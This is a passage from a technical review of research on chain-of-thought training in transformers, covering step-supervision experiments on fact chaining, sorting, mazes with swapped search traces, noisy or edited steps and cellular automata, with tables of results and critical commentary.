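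They suggest that the same mechanism may explain why Ren and colleagues saw language models' performance fall and then recover during fine-tuning on long traces. This remains a conjecture, because a language model doesn't receive a complete summary of its progress in a fixed slot at every step, and its traces rarely apply one simple update repeatedly. The solved model does show that a perfect fit to correct steps is compatible with very different behaviour beyond the training length, even when the architecture can represent the right procedure exactly.

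## Experiments comparing step-by-step and answer-only training

To test whether steps help ordinary transformers generalise, researchers train the same architecture on the same questions with and without steps, then test both models on a kind of question absent from the training data. The two runs rarely match in every other respect, because the steps add training signal and some experiments also change the model or the question.

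### Chaining two facts

Even a trace with one intermediate step can make a large difference. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) generated facts about 2,000 entities linked by 200 relations. A two-hop question names an entity and two relations, as in "the capital of the country where Alice was born". To answer it, the model has to find the intermediate entity, here Alice's country, which they call the bridge. The step-trained model learns to write the bridge and then the answer, while the answer-only model learns to write just the answer.

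Both models trained on all the single facts. The two-hop training questions used only 95% of those facts, with 7.2 questions per fact. The out-of-distribution questions chained facts from the other 5%, which the models had seen only individually.

The answer-only model, an eight-layer transformer, showed grokking. Long after fitting its training questions, it learned to answer new questions about the 95%, but it did not generalise to the other 5% even after millions of updates. When trained with intermediate steps, the same architecture was nearly perfect on new questions about the 95% within about 4,000 updates. It also generalised to the other 5%, and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports nearly 100% accuracy on the held-out combinations.

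A likely explanation is that the answer-only model has to do both lookups in one pass through its layers. Yao and colleagues traced the computation and found that the model identified the bridge by the fifth of its eight layers. This left the second lookup to the upper layers, which had not been trained to look up the held-out facts as second hops. The step-trained model writes the bridge down, so its second lookup starts again from the bottom layer. Even a two-layer transformer could learn the task this way. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* addresses the same weakness with a looped transformer, which reuses its layers and needs no extra labels, but the looped model's accuracy on the held-out combinations is not perfect.

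Yao and colleagues describe this as the composition of learned skills. The probability of an answer is a sum over possible bridges,

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, bridge) × P(bridge | question).

Step supervision trains both factors on the right-hand side of the equation, each of which is a single lookup that the model can reuse. Answer-only training fits only the left-hand side. The analysis also gives an upper bound on the out-of-distribution error. The bound increases with the mismatch between training and test data in each factor. It can explain why step training succeeds, but because it is only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that answer-only training must fail.

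They repeated the step-trained runs with two, four and eight layers. The larger models needed fewer updates and generalised in the same way. Step supervision uses the next-token loss, so the result is some evidence against the idea that the loss by itself makes larger models overfit, though all three models were small.

### A task that steps did not rescue

Pengmei and colleagues used a similar design with a wider range of tasks. Their models had 12 layers and the same dimensions as the smallest GPT-2. For the comparing and sorting tasks, the models were trained on 20,000 single facts and about 252,000 questions built from them. Every model in the table scored 100% on entities from the training questions. The table shows accuracy on the 10% of entities that those questions left out.

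| Task | Answer-only | With steps | Steps written correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the largest or smallest of three | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Sort three | 18% | 92% | 99% |
| Sort four | 4% | 83% | 98% |
| Follow two relations | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Find the entity that meets two conditions | 0% | 1% | 93% |

The sorting task gives partial credit for each entity in the right place, so listing the three entities in random order would score 33% on average. The answer-only model scored 18%, which suggests it was probably often naming entities that weren't in the question.

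The last task, list intersection, shows the limits of step supervision. The trace lists the entities that meet each condition, and the answer is the one entity on every list. The model usually wrote the lists correctly but could not pick out the common entity. With three conditions, it got only 7% of the answers right. Pengmei and colleagues tried several trace formats without success.

This failure fits the skills account, which predicts success only if the model has learned every skill a new question requires. The model could look up each list but could not compare them. Architecture matters too, since Mamba, the recurrent model that also failed on path-star graphs, did not generalise on the comparison task even with the same traces and a matched number of parameters.

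### How steps change the learning curve

Pengmei and colleagues also measured how accuracy on the left-out entities changed during training. On comparison and sorting, it followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates:

accuracy(t) = L / (1 + exp(−s(log₁₀ t − log₁₀ t₀))).

Here t is the number of updates, L is the accuracy ceiling, t₀ is the number of updates at which accuracy reaches half of L, and s controls how steeply accuracy rises. For the step-trained model that sorted three entities, the fitted values were L = 0.906, t₀ = 55,000 and s = 6.45. The curve gives an accuracy of 11% after 27,500 updates, 45% after 55,000 and 79% after 110,000.

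On these two tasks, step-by-step training made accuracy rise earlier and usually reach a higher maximum. Accuracy rose later on harder questions, reaching the half-way point after 55,000 updates with three entities and 118,000 with five. It rose earlier with more training questions, reaching the half-way point after 86,000 updates with 3.6 questions per fact and 55,000 with 12.6. Yao and colleagues found roughly the opposite for chained facts, where a smaller share of two-hop questions could speed up generalisation as long as it wasn't too small. They suggest that a larger share gives the model more to memorise before it learns the pattern.

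Some of the fitted ceilings are extrapolations. For sorting five entities with the least training data, the half-way point was 200,000 updates, which was when training ended. The model had therefore not reached the fitted ceiling of 74%.

Pengmei and colleagues compare step supervision to a catalyst, which speeds up a chemical reaction by lowering an energy barrier. In their analogy, the trace replaces one high barrier with two lower ones. They did not measure the barriers independently of the learning curves, so the analogy describes the faster learning but does little to explain it.

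### New lengths and finer steps

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, changed the size of the problem instead of the entities in it. One task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. For the list 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, the answer is three, the length of 1, 2, 5. They trained six-layer transformers on lists of 4 and 16 numbers and tested them on lists of 10. Another task is to count the routes to a position using steps of one, two or three when some positions are forbidden. For this task, they trained models on problems of size 20 and 40 and tested them on size 30. For two tasks that involve recovering equations from data, they fine-tuned the pretrained model Phi-3.5-mini.

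| Task | Answer-only, trained sizes | Answer-only, new size | Steps, trained sizes | Steps, new size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing subsequence | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Counting routes | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Equations, one to recover | 49% | 12.6% | 95% | 90.5% |
| Equations, several to recover | 39% | 2% | 100% | 95.9% |

The large gap at new sizes appears on all four tasks, even though the step-trained models faced a stricter test that also checked their intermediate results. At trained sizes, the answer-only models were near-perfect on only one task in the table, although Wang and colleagues describe them as near-perfect in-distribution in the version published in 2026. On the equation tasks, answer-only training mostly failed to learn even the trained sizes, so those results show a failure to learn as well as to generalise.

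They suggest that an answer-only model can use input length to tell the two kinds of training problem apart and apply a separate memorised rule to each. Neither rule would work at a third length.

Steps may also help because they give the model answers to shorter problems. The trace records the best result so far after each number. For 3, 1, 4, 2, 5, these running results are 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, and the fourth is the answer for the shorter list 3, 1, 4, 2. A trace for 16 numbers therefore contains the answer for its first ten. Wang and colleagues treat this overlap as the reason steps help, and prove a bound in which more overlap means a smaller shift between training and test data. But the overlap also means that the step-trained model's data included answers to ten-number problems, while the answer-only model's data included none. A fairer baseline would train the answer-only model on lists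 of every length up to 16. The test length also lies between two trained lengths, so the test doesn't measure performance on problems longer than those in training.

To study the effect of finer steps, Wang and colleagues kept each step of a trace with a probability of 30%, 50%, 70% or 100%. Accuracy at the new size rose with the share of steps kept. With 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, complete traces gave an accuracy of roughly 55–75%, while models with less step supervision stayed below 40%. This agrees with Malach's result that steps become much harder to learn as they combine more of the computation. But because the steps were deleted at random, the model couldn't predict which ones a trace would skip, so the incomplete traces were inconsistent as well as coarse. In preliminary experiments, removing a fixed portion of the steps also seriously harmed performance at new sizes.

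The content of the steps matters as well as their number. On the harder equation task, repeating the relevant conditions before each step raised accuracy from 44% to 97% on the sizes used in training, and from 13% to about 95% on the new size.

### When answer-only success comes from the data

A model trained only on answers can also do well on held-out questions without doing the reasoning. Maltoni and Ferrara (2026) found this in both tasks they studied in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*.

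In their logic task, the model reads five rules, such as K → F and A → B, and has to decide whether another rule follows from them. A step-trained model writes out the chain of rules before giving its answer. A transformer with two layers and 144,384 parameters reached about 100% on both training and validation questions after training on only 3,072 examples. When it completed a rule, more than 99% of the relevant attention went to the matching rule in the question, which is unusually direct evidence that a model has learned the generating structure. But training was unreliable. Only about 20% of runs with the small model succeeded within 250 passes over the data, compared with 80% for a larger one.

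Maltoni and Ferrara trained a six-layer model on answers alone, using up to 150,000 examples. It fitted its training set almost perfectly but stayed near chance on validation questions. The comparison with step-by-step training is not matched, but the answer-only model had the advantage of being larger and having more data.

A small answer-only model did learn an earlier version of the dataset, but the researchers found that it was counting letters. Only the negative examples had an extra letter, which broke the chain, so the model could get the answer by counting the distinct letters without following any rules. A random validation split could not expose this shortcut because the held-out examples had the same flaw.

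The same thing happened with binary trees. The step-trained model received the links of a 16-node tree in random order and wrote the path from the root to a given leaf. With six layers and 150,000 examples, it reached 99.9% accuracy on both training and validation data. The answer-only models had a different task. The researchers removed one link, and the models had to say whether the root still connected to the leaf. They reached 80–90% accuracy on a dataset from earlier work. In that dataset, every parent off the main path had a lower number than its child, so a link to a lower-numbered child had to start on the main path. Once Maltoni and Ferrara removed this pattern, accuracy fell to 50–60%.

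It is less obvious why the step-trained model learned the trees, because its first move can require a search all the way back from the leaf, and models failed on path-star graphs because of this same difficulty. Maltoni and Ferrara found that the model first learned the nodes nearest the leaf and the shorter paths, then built on these to learn longer ones. Their trees vary in depth, so they contain the smaller searches that Frydenlund argued path-star graphs lack. The order of the steps still mattered. A two-layer model reached 54% when writing from root to leaf, but 99.7% after two passes over the data when writing from leaf to root.

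### Problems longer than any in training

Researchers have questioned whether models can apply learned steps to larger problems since at least 2023, when Dziri and colleagues published *Faith and Fate*. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on worked solutions to tasks such as multi-digit multiplication. The model did well on problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. GPT-3 is now several generations old, and later experiments suggest that how well models extend learned steps depends heavily on the task.

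In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained one-layer transformers to track a changing state through a series of five actions. In one task, the state moves around a cycle of six positions. In the other, each action shuffles five positions, and the model must track one of them. They counted a problem as solved only if the model generated every step correctly from its own earlier steps.

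On the clock task, the model remained nearly perfect on problems with up to 160 actions. On the shuffling task, it could only solve problems up to a few times longer than those in training. Huang and colleagues trace the difference to how sharply the model learns to focus its attention. Only one clock action takes a given position to another given position, but 24 of the 120 possible shuffles do. In the shuffling task, many irrelevant actions in the input therefore give the same result as the relevant one, so the model learns to focus less precisely. This does little harm with five actions, but longer problems contain more irrelevant actions to draw attention away.

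Self-training extended the method to longer problems. A model trained on problems with five actions generated traces for problems with ten, and the researchers trained it on those traces. After they repeated the doubling up to 40 actions, the model was nearly perfect on problems with 160. This works only if each model is already reliable at twice its training length, since nobody corrects the traces.

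The models used no positional encoding, so they had to find each action by its variable name. Language models usually encode position, which Huang and colleagues consider a plausible cause of failures on longer inputs. The experiments had no answer-only baseline, so they show how far steps can extend but not how much worse a model would do without steps.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* compares training with and without intermediate steps on a set of symbolic sequence operations called Atom-Task. Only the models trained with steps generalised from shorter chains to longer ones. Writing out the current state was crucial, because each step has to contain enough information to determine the next.

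### Whether extra training signal explains the gap

Most of these experiments use the same number of questions or updates for both training methods. This favours step-by-step training, because a trace gives the model more targets per question and takes more computation to process. How much this matters varies between experiments.

In Maltoni and Ferrara's logic task, each step-trained output has 23 tokens, so 3,072 examples provide about 71,000 targets, many of them punctuation. The answer-only model failed even with up to 150,000 examples, each with one target. On chained facts, writing the bridge only doubles the number of targets per question. That can't explain why the step-trained model generalised within thousands of updates while the answer-only model failed after millions. When Pengmei and colleagues plotted sorting accuracy against estimated training compute, the step-trained models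 kept their advantage. On their comparison task, the gap was small enough (96% against 91%) that the longer sequences might explain it.

The results of Wang and colleagues are harder to judge because their descriptions of the data conflict. They say that answer-only accuracy at new sizes stayed low with up to 10 million examples, but they describe datasets of 1,000 to 30,000 examples in their set-up and mention 100,000 in their conclusion. A trace for 16 numbers has 15 steps of about six tokens each, or roughly 90 targets. Answer-only models trained on 10 million examples would therefore have had more targets than a model trained on 10,000 traces, but with 30,000 examples they would have had far fewer than a model trained on 30,000 traces.

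Step-trained models also do more computation when they answer. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tests whether extra computation helps by itself, by adding internal reasoning states that the model can use before answering and applying a loss to the answer alone. In one comparison, this raised the best accuracy only from 32.98% to 33.81%, while written steps reached 60.20%. Extra computation may be enough on some other problems. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) describes earlier work in which repeated filler tokens did almost as well as a real trace on 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers that add up to zero. The model can check many combinations in parallel on 3SUM, but filler did not seem to replace traces whose steps depend on one another. In the experiments of *Beyond Semantics* (2025), training on traces unrelated to the problem worked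 about as well as training on correct ones, and both beat training on solutions alone.

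## Whether the content of the steps matters

The evidence is mixed on the obvious explanation for the success of step supervision, which is that the model learns the procedure the steps describe and then carries it out. If this is right, steps from a different problem should be useless as training data, and changing a step should change the answer. Experiments mostly contradict the first prediction, but the best recent experiment on the second supports it.

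### Search traces from the wrong maze

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes in a 30×30 grid. One model learned to write only a route through each maze. A second learned to write the trace of an A* search before the route. A third trained on the same data as the second, but with the traces randomly shuffled among the mazes, so that each trace recorded a search of a different maze.

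Training used Wilson mazes, which have no loops, and random-wall mazes, which can have them. Of the test mazes, the Kruskal and depth-first mazes have no loops, but those called caves can. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test mazes for which each model wrote a legal route to the goal, whether or not it was the shortest.

| Training mazes | Traces | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave | Random walls |
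|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | none | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | correct | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson | swapped | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | correct | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | swapped | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Training on traces raised accuracy on Wilson mazes from 10% to about 80%, and traces swapped from other mazes helped about as much as the correct ones. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid search of the maze in their input. Their traces usually began by expanding a wall or a cell other than the start.

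The paper emphasises that swapped traces did better out of distribution. The largest gap was on caves, where the model trained on random-wall mazes solved 95.4% with swapped traces and 62.1% with correct ones. But the gap was just as large on random-wall mazes, so the advantage is not specific to unfamiliar mazes. Swapped traces still did better when the researchers repeated the random-wall runs from different starting parameters, though the gap on random-wall mazes was 22 points instead of 33.

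Models trained on correct traces also sometimes found a route without a valid search. On random-wall mazes, 19% of their correct routes followed an invalid trace. The researchers also trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8% of new mazes in that range, and 88% of its correct routes had valid traces. It solved 16.2% of mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, and only 52% of those routes had valid traces. This test is strict, because a single illegal operation invalidates a trace. A 4,000-token trace has about 800 operations, so one error in every 1,200 operations would invalidate about half of such traces. The swapped traces are stronger evidence, since they contain no information about the route.

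### What else could produce the gain

One possibility is that a trace of several thousand tokens helps by giving the model thousands of extra positions at which to work on the maze, whatever those tokens are. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman found in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that filler tokens work almost as well as a real trace on 3SUM. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) located some of this hidden computation in large language models. When a model had to add two recalled numbers, its activations encoded the first number early in the filler, the second later, and the sum just before the answer.

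However, Pfau and colleagues found that models learned to use filler only with specific, dense supervision, which swapped traces don't obviously provide. The traces may instead have helped as extra training targets. Each one records a real search, where every new cell is next to the one that led to it and takes one more step to reach. A model could learn how the grid's cells connect by predicting such traces, and training on routes alone gives it far fewer targets to learn this from. Training a model on meaningless filler of the same length would help separate the two explanations, but the swapped-trace paper doesn't include this test.

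Regularisation seems less likely to be the main cause. An irrelevant trace might make the training data harder to memorise, but training made only four passes over the data (250,000 updates on batches of eight mazes), which is usually too few for serious overfitting.

*State over Tokens* (2025) points out that the tokens a model writes may have a function unrelated to their meaning in English. In principle, a trace about the wrong maze could contain a private code for the right one. Swapped training does not push a model towards such a code, because the traces in the training data are independent of the mazes. Any computation about the right maze is therefore more likely to happen in the activations than through the choice of tokens.

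Part of the gain also comes from the weakness of the baseline. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the search traces written in structured English.

| Fine-tuning data | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes alone | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
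| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

Swapped traces gave no clear benefit over routes alone, and correct traces were much better than either on depth-first mazes. The paper calls these results largely consistent with the earlier ones, but they look rather different when the rows are compared. The researchers acknowledge that the pretrained model may have seen maze problems before, which would have left it less to learn from any kind of trace.

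There is also some evidence that correct content becomes more valuable as problems get longer. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* compared a model trained on correct traces with one trained on swapped traces, using grade-school maths problems. The second model's accuracy fell sharply relative to the first's as the number of operations grew.

Training on correct traces gave worse results than training on swapped ones on random-wall mazes, probably because mistakes in a trace harm only a model that uses it. The models trained on correct traces often kept writing until they reached the 32,000-token limit without giving a route. In 31% of the random-wall model's responses, the first error was in the trace format, compared with 4% for its counterpart trained on swapped traces. In another test, a model trained on correct Wilson traces solved only 5 of 100 trivial grids in which the start and goal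 lay in open space. A* solves such grids easily, so this model had learned to imitate searches of Wilson mazes without learning the general algorithm.

### A longer procedure that is easier to learn

Even when every step is correct, some procedures are easier to learn than others. Alberghi, Demyanenko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning*, trained a three-layer transformer to find the cheapest path through a graph whose nodes are arranged in layers. Each step in the trace names a partial path and its cost. Suppose the start S leads to A at a cost of 2 and to B at a cost of 1, both lead on to C at costs of 2 and 1 respectively, and C leads to the goal T at a cost of 1. Two correct traces are:

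- Dynamic programming: SA 2, SB 1, SAC 4, SBC 2, SBCT 3
- Depth-first search: SA 2, SAC 4, SACT 5, SB 1, SBC 2, SBCT 3

Dynamic programming finishes each layer before starting the next, so it extends only the lowest-weight path to C. Depth-first search follows a path to the end, then has to go back when it finds a lower-weight path to C. The graphs in the experiment had up to seven layers after the start. On these graphs, depth-first traces averaged 58 steps, about 75% more than the average of 33 for dynamic-programming traces.

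All the models were trained on next-token prediction, with the graph excluded from the loss. With 128 million training tokens each, the model trained on depth-first traces found the lowest-weight path in new graphs more often than the one trained on dynamic programming, even though its traces were longer and it therefore trained on about a third fewer graphs. The gap was larger when both models trained on about 200,000 graphs. A model trained on answers alone had failed to generalise to the larger graphs after about 340,000 examples.

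Length alone doesn't explain the advantage. Alberghi and colleagues made dynamic-programming traces longer than depth-first ones by writing every step twice in a row, and accuracy fell slightly. When they repeated steps at random points instead, the model tended to get stuck in loops. When it always chose the most probable token, it wrote 231 steps on average and found the cheapest path 18% of the time. Sampling from its predicted probabilities reduced the average to 74 steps and raised accuracy to 81%. They also built traces by extending a randomly chosen path, in any layer, at each step. These traces were about 30% longer than dynamic-programming ones but gave the lowest accuracy of the three search orders.

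Alberghi and colleagues attribute the results to next-token confidence, the average probability the model gives to the tokens it generates. Their dynamic-programming traces list the paths within each layer in random order. If a layer has 18 connections still to list, the model can give the right one a probability of only 1/18. Depth-first search continues from the node it has just reached, so if that node has three onward connections, the probability is 1/3. Confidence was highest for depth-first traces and lowest for the traces in random order, which matches the ranking by accuracy. On this account, a predictable trace gives a clearer training signal because less of the training goes toward choices that no rule could predict.

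This is a correlation, and the results of repeating every step are evidence against its simplest form, in which accuracy rises with average confidence. The second copy of a step is easy to predict, so repetition should raise average confidence, but it did not raise accuracy. A better test would list the paths within each layer in a fixed order, which would make the dynamic programming steps more predictable without adding any.

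The shortest-path models seem to have learned the procedure in their traces. When they answered correctly, they mostly wrote perfect traces and explored the graph in the expected order. In depth-first training, the models often improved suddenly around the start of the second pass through the data, when the share of steps with a correct cost rose from 33% to 97%.

### Steps with errors in them

Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied what happens when only some of the steps are wrong. Each of their examples has a question, one step and an answer, in arithmetic modulo 97:

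2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96

The answer is 96 because 18 − 19 = −1, and −1 + 97 = 96. In some training examples, the researchers replaced the 18 in the step with a random number. In others, they replaced the 2 or the 9 in the question. They always kept the final answer to the original question.

The model can compute the answer from the step or directly from the question. Both methods fit clean data perfectly, so the loss does not favour either. To find out which one a model used, the researchers changed the number in the step and checked whether the answer changed. Models trained on clean data relied on the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since computing the answer from the step takes one operation instead of two.

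Models continued to rely on the step when a few steps were wrong, but above a threshold they rapidly stopped doing so. With errors in 10% of steps and 1% of questions, a small transformer went through three stages:

- It first computed the answer from the step, which gave an accuracy of about 90%.
- It then compared the two, and gave every answer a similar probability when the question and the step disagreed.
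- Finally it ignored the step and computed the answer from the question, which raised accuracy to about 99%.

Next-token training had pushed the model towards the more reliable source. The disagreement came late here, whereas Pengmei and colleagues observed an early phase in which answers and traces disagree before they come to agree. When the error rates were reversed, the model continued to use the step. Wang and colleagues also found that a five-layer model stopped using the steps sooner than a three-layer one, and that models kept using the steps despite more errors when the question was harder to solve directly.

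This may explain a puzzling result from the maze experiments. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped three-quarters of the traces, accuracy fell to 60%, but it recovered when they swapped all of them. They conclude that it matters more for traces to be consistent than correct. But a mixed dataset also requires the model to learn two methods, one that uses the trace and one that works without it, each from part of the data. When every trace is swapped, only the second method is useful.

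Errors also do more harm when they carry forward into later steps. *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data* (2024) trained models on worked solutions to addition, mixed arithmetic and finding medians. The models tolerated a great deal of noise in isolated parts of the solutions, even when every training example contained some. When errors carried forward into all later steps, noise levels above 0.5 destroyed performance on every task.

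Fine-tuning a pretrained model on worked solutions may mostly bring out an ability it already has. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) found that fine-tuning on 50 solutions with wrong final answers worked about as well as on 50 correct ones. The incorrect solutions still addressed the right problem, unlike swapped traces, and many probably contained valid steps.

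### Larger models and edited steps

*Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (Xin, 2026) provides the strongest recent evidence that models use the content of their steps. Xin tested 25 open models without training them further. Each problem puts the letters A to D in four boxes and lists between 2 and 24 swaps. After three worked examples, the model must write the arrangement after each swap and then the final arrangement.

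Xin tested whether the answer depends on the steps by replacing one arrangement with a wrong but possible one and letting the model continue. Suppose the correct arrangement is BACD, the edited one is CABD, and the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4. A model that uses the written step will produce CADB, while one that has kept track of the letters independently could return to the correct arrangement, BADC. The table shows the results for Qwen3 models after post-training, which turns a pretrained model into an assistant.

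| Parameters | Steps correct up to the edited position | Follows the edit | Follows it when those steps were correct | Solves two swaps without steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 22.5% | 17.8% | 43.5% | 8.7% |
| 1.7B | 93.4% | 85.4% | 86.1% | 23.3% |
| 4B | 96.2% | 91.3% | 91.2% | 46.3% |
| 8B | 88.8% | 94.1% | 94.1% | 44.7% |
| 14B | 99.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 58.3% |

The steps in the first and third results columns come from a separate, unedited run of the model. Larger Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models also followed edits more often. Across all 25 models, the correlation between following the edit and writing correct steps was 0.99. Xin concludes that more capable models rely more on what they write, and that model size still matters on problems where the model's own steps had been correct.

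However, the trend partly reflects skill at finishing the problem, because a model counts as following an edit only if it carries out all the remaining swaps correctly. A model that relies entirely on the written arrangement and gets each swap right 97% of the time will complete 12 more swaps only 69% of the time. Checking that its earlier steps were correct doesn't remove this effect. Failures to follow the edit were mostly new mistakes. No model, whatever its size, ignored the edit and returned to the correct sequence more than 6% of the time, which is better evidence of reliance on the written steps than the rising trend is.

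### Whether task difficulty reconciles the results

Lanham and colleagues found earlier that larger models often depend less on their written reasoning. Xin suggests that whether this dependence rises or falls with model size depends on whether the model could solve the problem without the reasoning. On box problems with four or more swaps, even the most capable models scored no better than chance when they had to answer immediately, so they needed the written arrangements. With two swaps, the larger models could often answer directly. Xin expects models to eventually rely less on short traces as they improve, but this remains a prediction because Xin reports how often models followed edits only for all problem lengths combined.

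Several training results fit this explanation. Qwen3-8B could learn Wilson mazes from routes alone, and the content of the traces hardly mattered there. On depth-first mazes, where training on routes alone worked less well, correct traces had a large advantage. In the arithmetic experiments, the skipped computation was small enough for a three-layer transformer to do internally. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) found a similar change during training. The model's reasoning became longer as it learned a task and shorter as it mastered it. After training, the model kept its performance without the reasoning tokens.

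A model can also rely on its intermediate steps and still recover from errors in them. According to Xin, another group found that larger models recover better from mistakes inserted into mathematical reasoning. An arithmetic mistake usually contradicts something in the question, so the model can correct it by recalculating one quantity. To recover from an edited box arrangement, the model would have to redo every earlier swap.

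What a model can do internally depends on how it was trained, as well as on its size and the problem. The small maze models solved 10% of Wilson mazes after training on routes alone and 83% after training on swapped traces, although neither kind of data gave them useful steps. Xin's models failed on box problems with four swaps, but their only practice was three worked examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on answers alone might raise that limit.

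## When visible intermediate states help and when they hurt

Step supervision usually makes each intermediate state both a target and an input, but researchers can separate these roles by training a model to predict intermediate states that it never receives as input. Whether having them as input helps depends on what the model has to learn.

### Predicting states without reading them

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change at once according to the same local rule. Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, used rows of 20 cells, each 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of the two cells on each side. These five cells can form 32 patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each pattern, so there are 2³² possible rules, or about 4.3 billion. The model received ten successive states of a row and had to infer the rule from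 them. None of the test rules appeared in training.

Burtsev's four-layer transformer predicted all the unknown states at once, with mask tokens in their place, instead of generating tokens from left to right. It predicted 96% of the cells in the next state correctly. The table shows its accuracy on later states under four kinds of training.

| Targets | Is the rule in the input? | Two states ahead | Three or four ahead |
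|---|---|---|---|
| One future state | no | 0.80 | below 0.75 |
| Each of the next four states | no | 0.95 | about 0.75 |
| One future state and the rule | no | 0.91 | about 0.85 |
| One future state | yes | nearly 1 | about 0.75 |

Adding intermediate states as targets raised accuracy by 15 points at two states ahead but helped little further ahead. Adding the rule as a target helped less at two states and more at three or four. Burtsev suggests that predicting the rule makes the model represent it internally, which then helps it predict further ahead. But in the last row, a model given the rule directly did no better at three or four states than one trained on intermediate states, which makes this explanation harder to accept.

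A follow-up, *Beyond Memorization* (2025), did not reproduce the gains. It used the same kind of automaton but a narrower, decoder-only transformer, and it counted a prediction as correct only if all 20 cells were right. Accuracy was 95% for the next state, 40% for two steps ahead and below 25% for three or four. Adding the intermediate states or the rule as extra targets did not help. The difference in architecture, scoring or both may explain the conflicting results. If errors were independent, a model that got 96% of cells right would get all 20 right only 44% of the time. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, found a similar gap on a two-dimensional grid, where a convolutional network predicted 96.3% of cells correctly but completed only 18.9% of eight-frame sequences without a mistake.

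### Reading the states back

The result changed when the model in *Beyond Memorization* wrote each state token by token and used it as input for the next. Its accuracy was then above 90% for up to four states ahead. Its targets were still the successive states of the row, as in the parallel version.

Writing down each intermediate state seems to reduce the number of layers a model needs, because it then needs only enough for one update at a time. In Burtsev's experiments with intermediate targets, the model needed two layers to predict the next state, four to predict two states ahead, seven for three and ten for four. *Beyond Memorization* reports that predictions three states ahead kept improving up to about 12 layers, while predictions four states ahead stayed poor even with 16. Making the model wider hardly helped.

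Writing the states also takes more computation, but that can't explain a similar result from Guo and Liu. They trained a diffusion model to continue Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, for eight frames. The model could revise all eight frames together, or finish them one at a time, keeping each fixed as input for the next. Both methods used the same weights and eight passes through the network. The model got every cell right in 42.2% of sequences when it revised the frames together and in 99.9% when it finished them one at a time.

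Finishing frames in order, rather than revising them jointly, helped on the Game of Life, where a later state depends on every update before it. It made almost no difference for moving billiard balls, with 100% correct compared with 99.2% for joint revision. A ball's later position follows from its current position and velocity in a single calculation.

### Inferring a rule from the context

Models can also learn to infer an unfamiliar rule through ordinary next-token prediction, with every earlier state visible. Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on automata in one and two dimensions, with a new rule for each sequence. In some of these automata, the rule gives only the probability of each next value. The best possible prediction then comes from counting. If a neighbourhood pattern c has appeared n times so far, and the value y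 followed it m times, the probability of y is

(m + α) / (n + Vα),

where V is the number of values a cell can take and α describes how the researchers drew the rules. Suppose there are two values, α is 1, and a pattern has appeared four times, followed by 1 on three of them. The best estimate for 1 is then 4/6, or about 67%.

The trained models came within 0.005 nats of this ideal predictor on unseen rules, and their continuations of deterministic automata were nearly perfect. Their attention patterns matched the counting method. The first layer gathered the cells that determine the next value, and the second found earlier places where the same pattern had occurred. But the method can't predict what follows a pattern that hasn't appeared yet, so the formula gives every value the same probability, 1/V.

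Guo and Liu found standard transformers less reliable at inferring rules. As model size increased from 0.17 million to 6.6 million parameters, the share of perfect sequences on unseen rules rose from 26% to 86%, fell to 37%, then rose to 53%. The larger models scored almost the same on new sequences from the training rules, so overfitting doesn't explain the drop. Some runs never learned to use the evidence in the context. When the researchers gave each token its cell's neighbourhood from the previous frame, the smallest model reached 99.9%.

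### Monoid worlds

A model that counts patterns needs to have seen the relevant pattern earlier in the sequence. But some facts appear nowhere in the data and follow instead from a regularity that runs through all of it. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson tested whether models learn such regularities and use them to fill in missing facts.

Their test cases are monoid worlds, which have a finite set of states and some actions. The current state and the action determine the next state. For example, let the states 0, 1, 2 and 3 be four directions a person can face. The action R, a right turn, adds 1, and L, a left turn, subtracts 1, wrapping around between 3 and 0. Turning left and then right brings the person back to the starting direction, so L and R are inverses.

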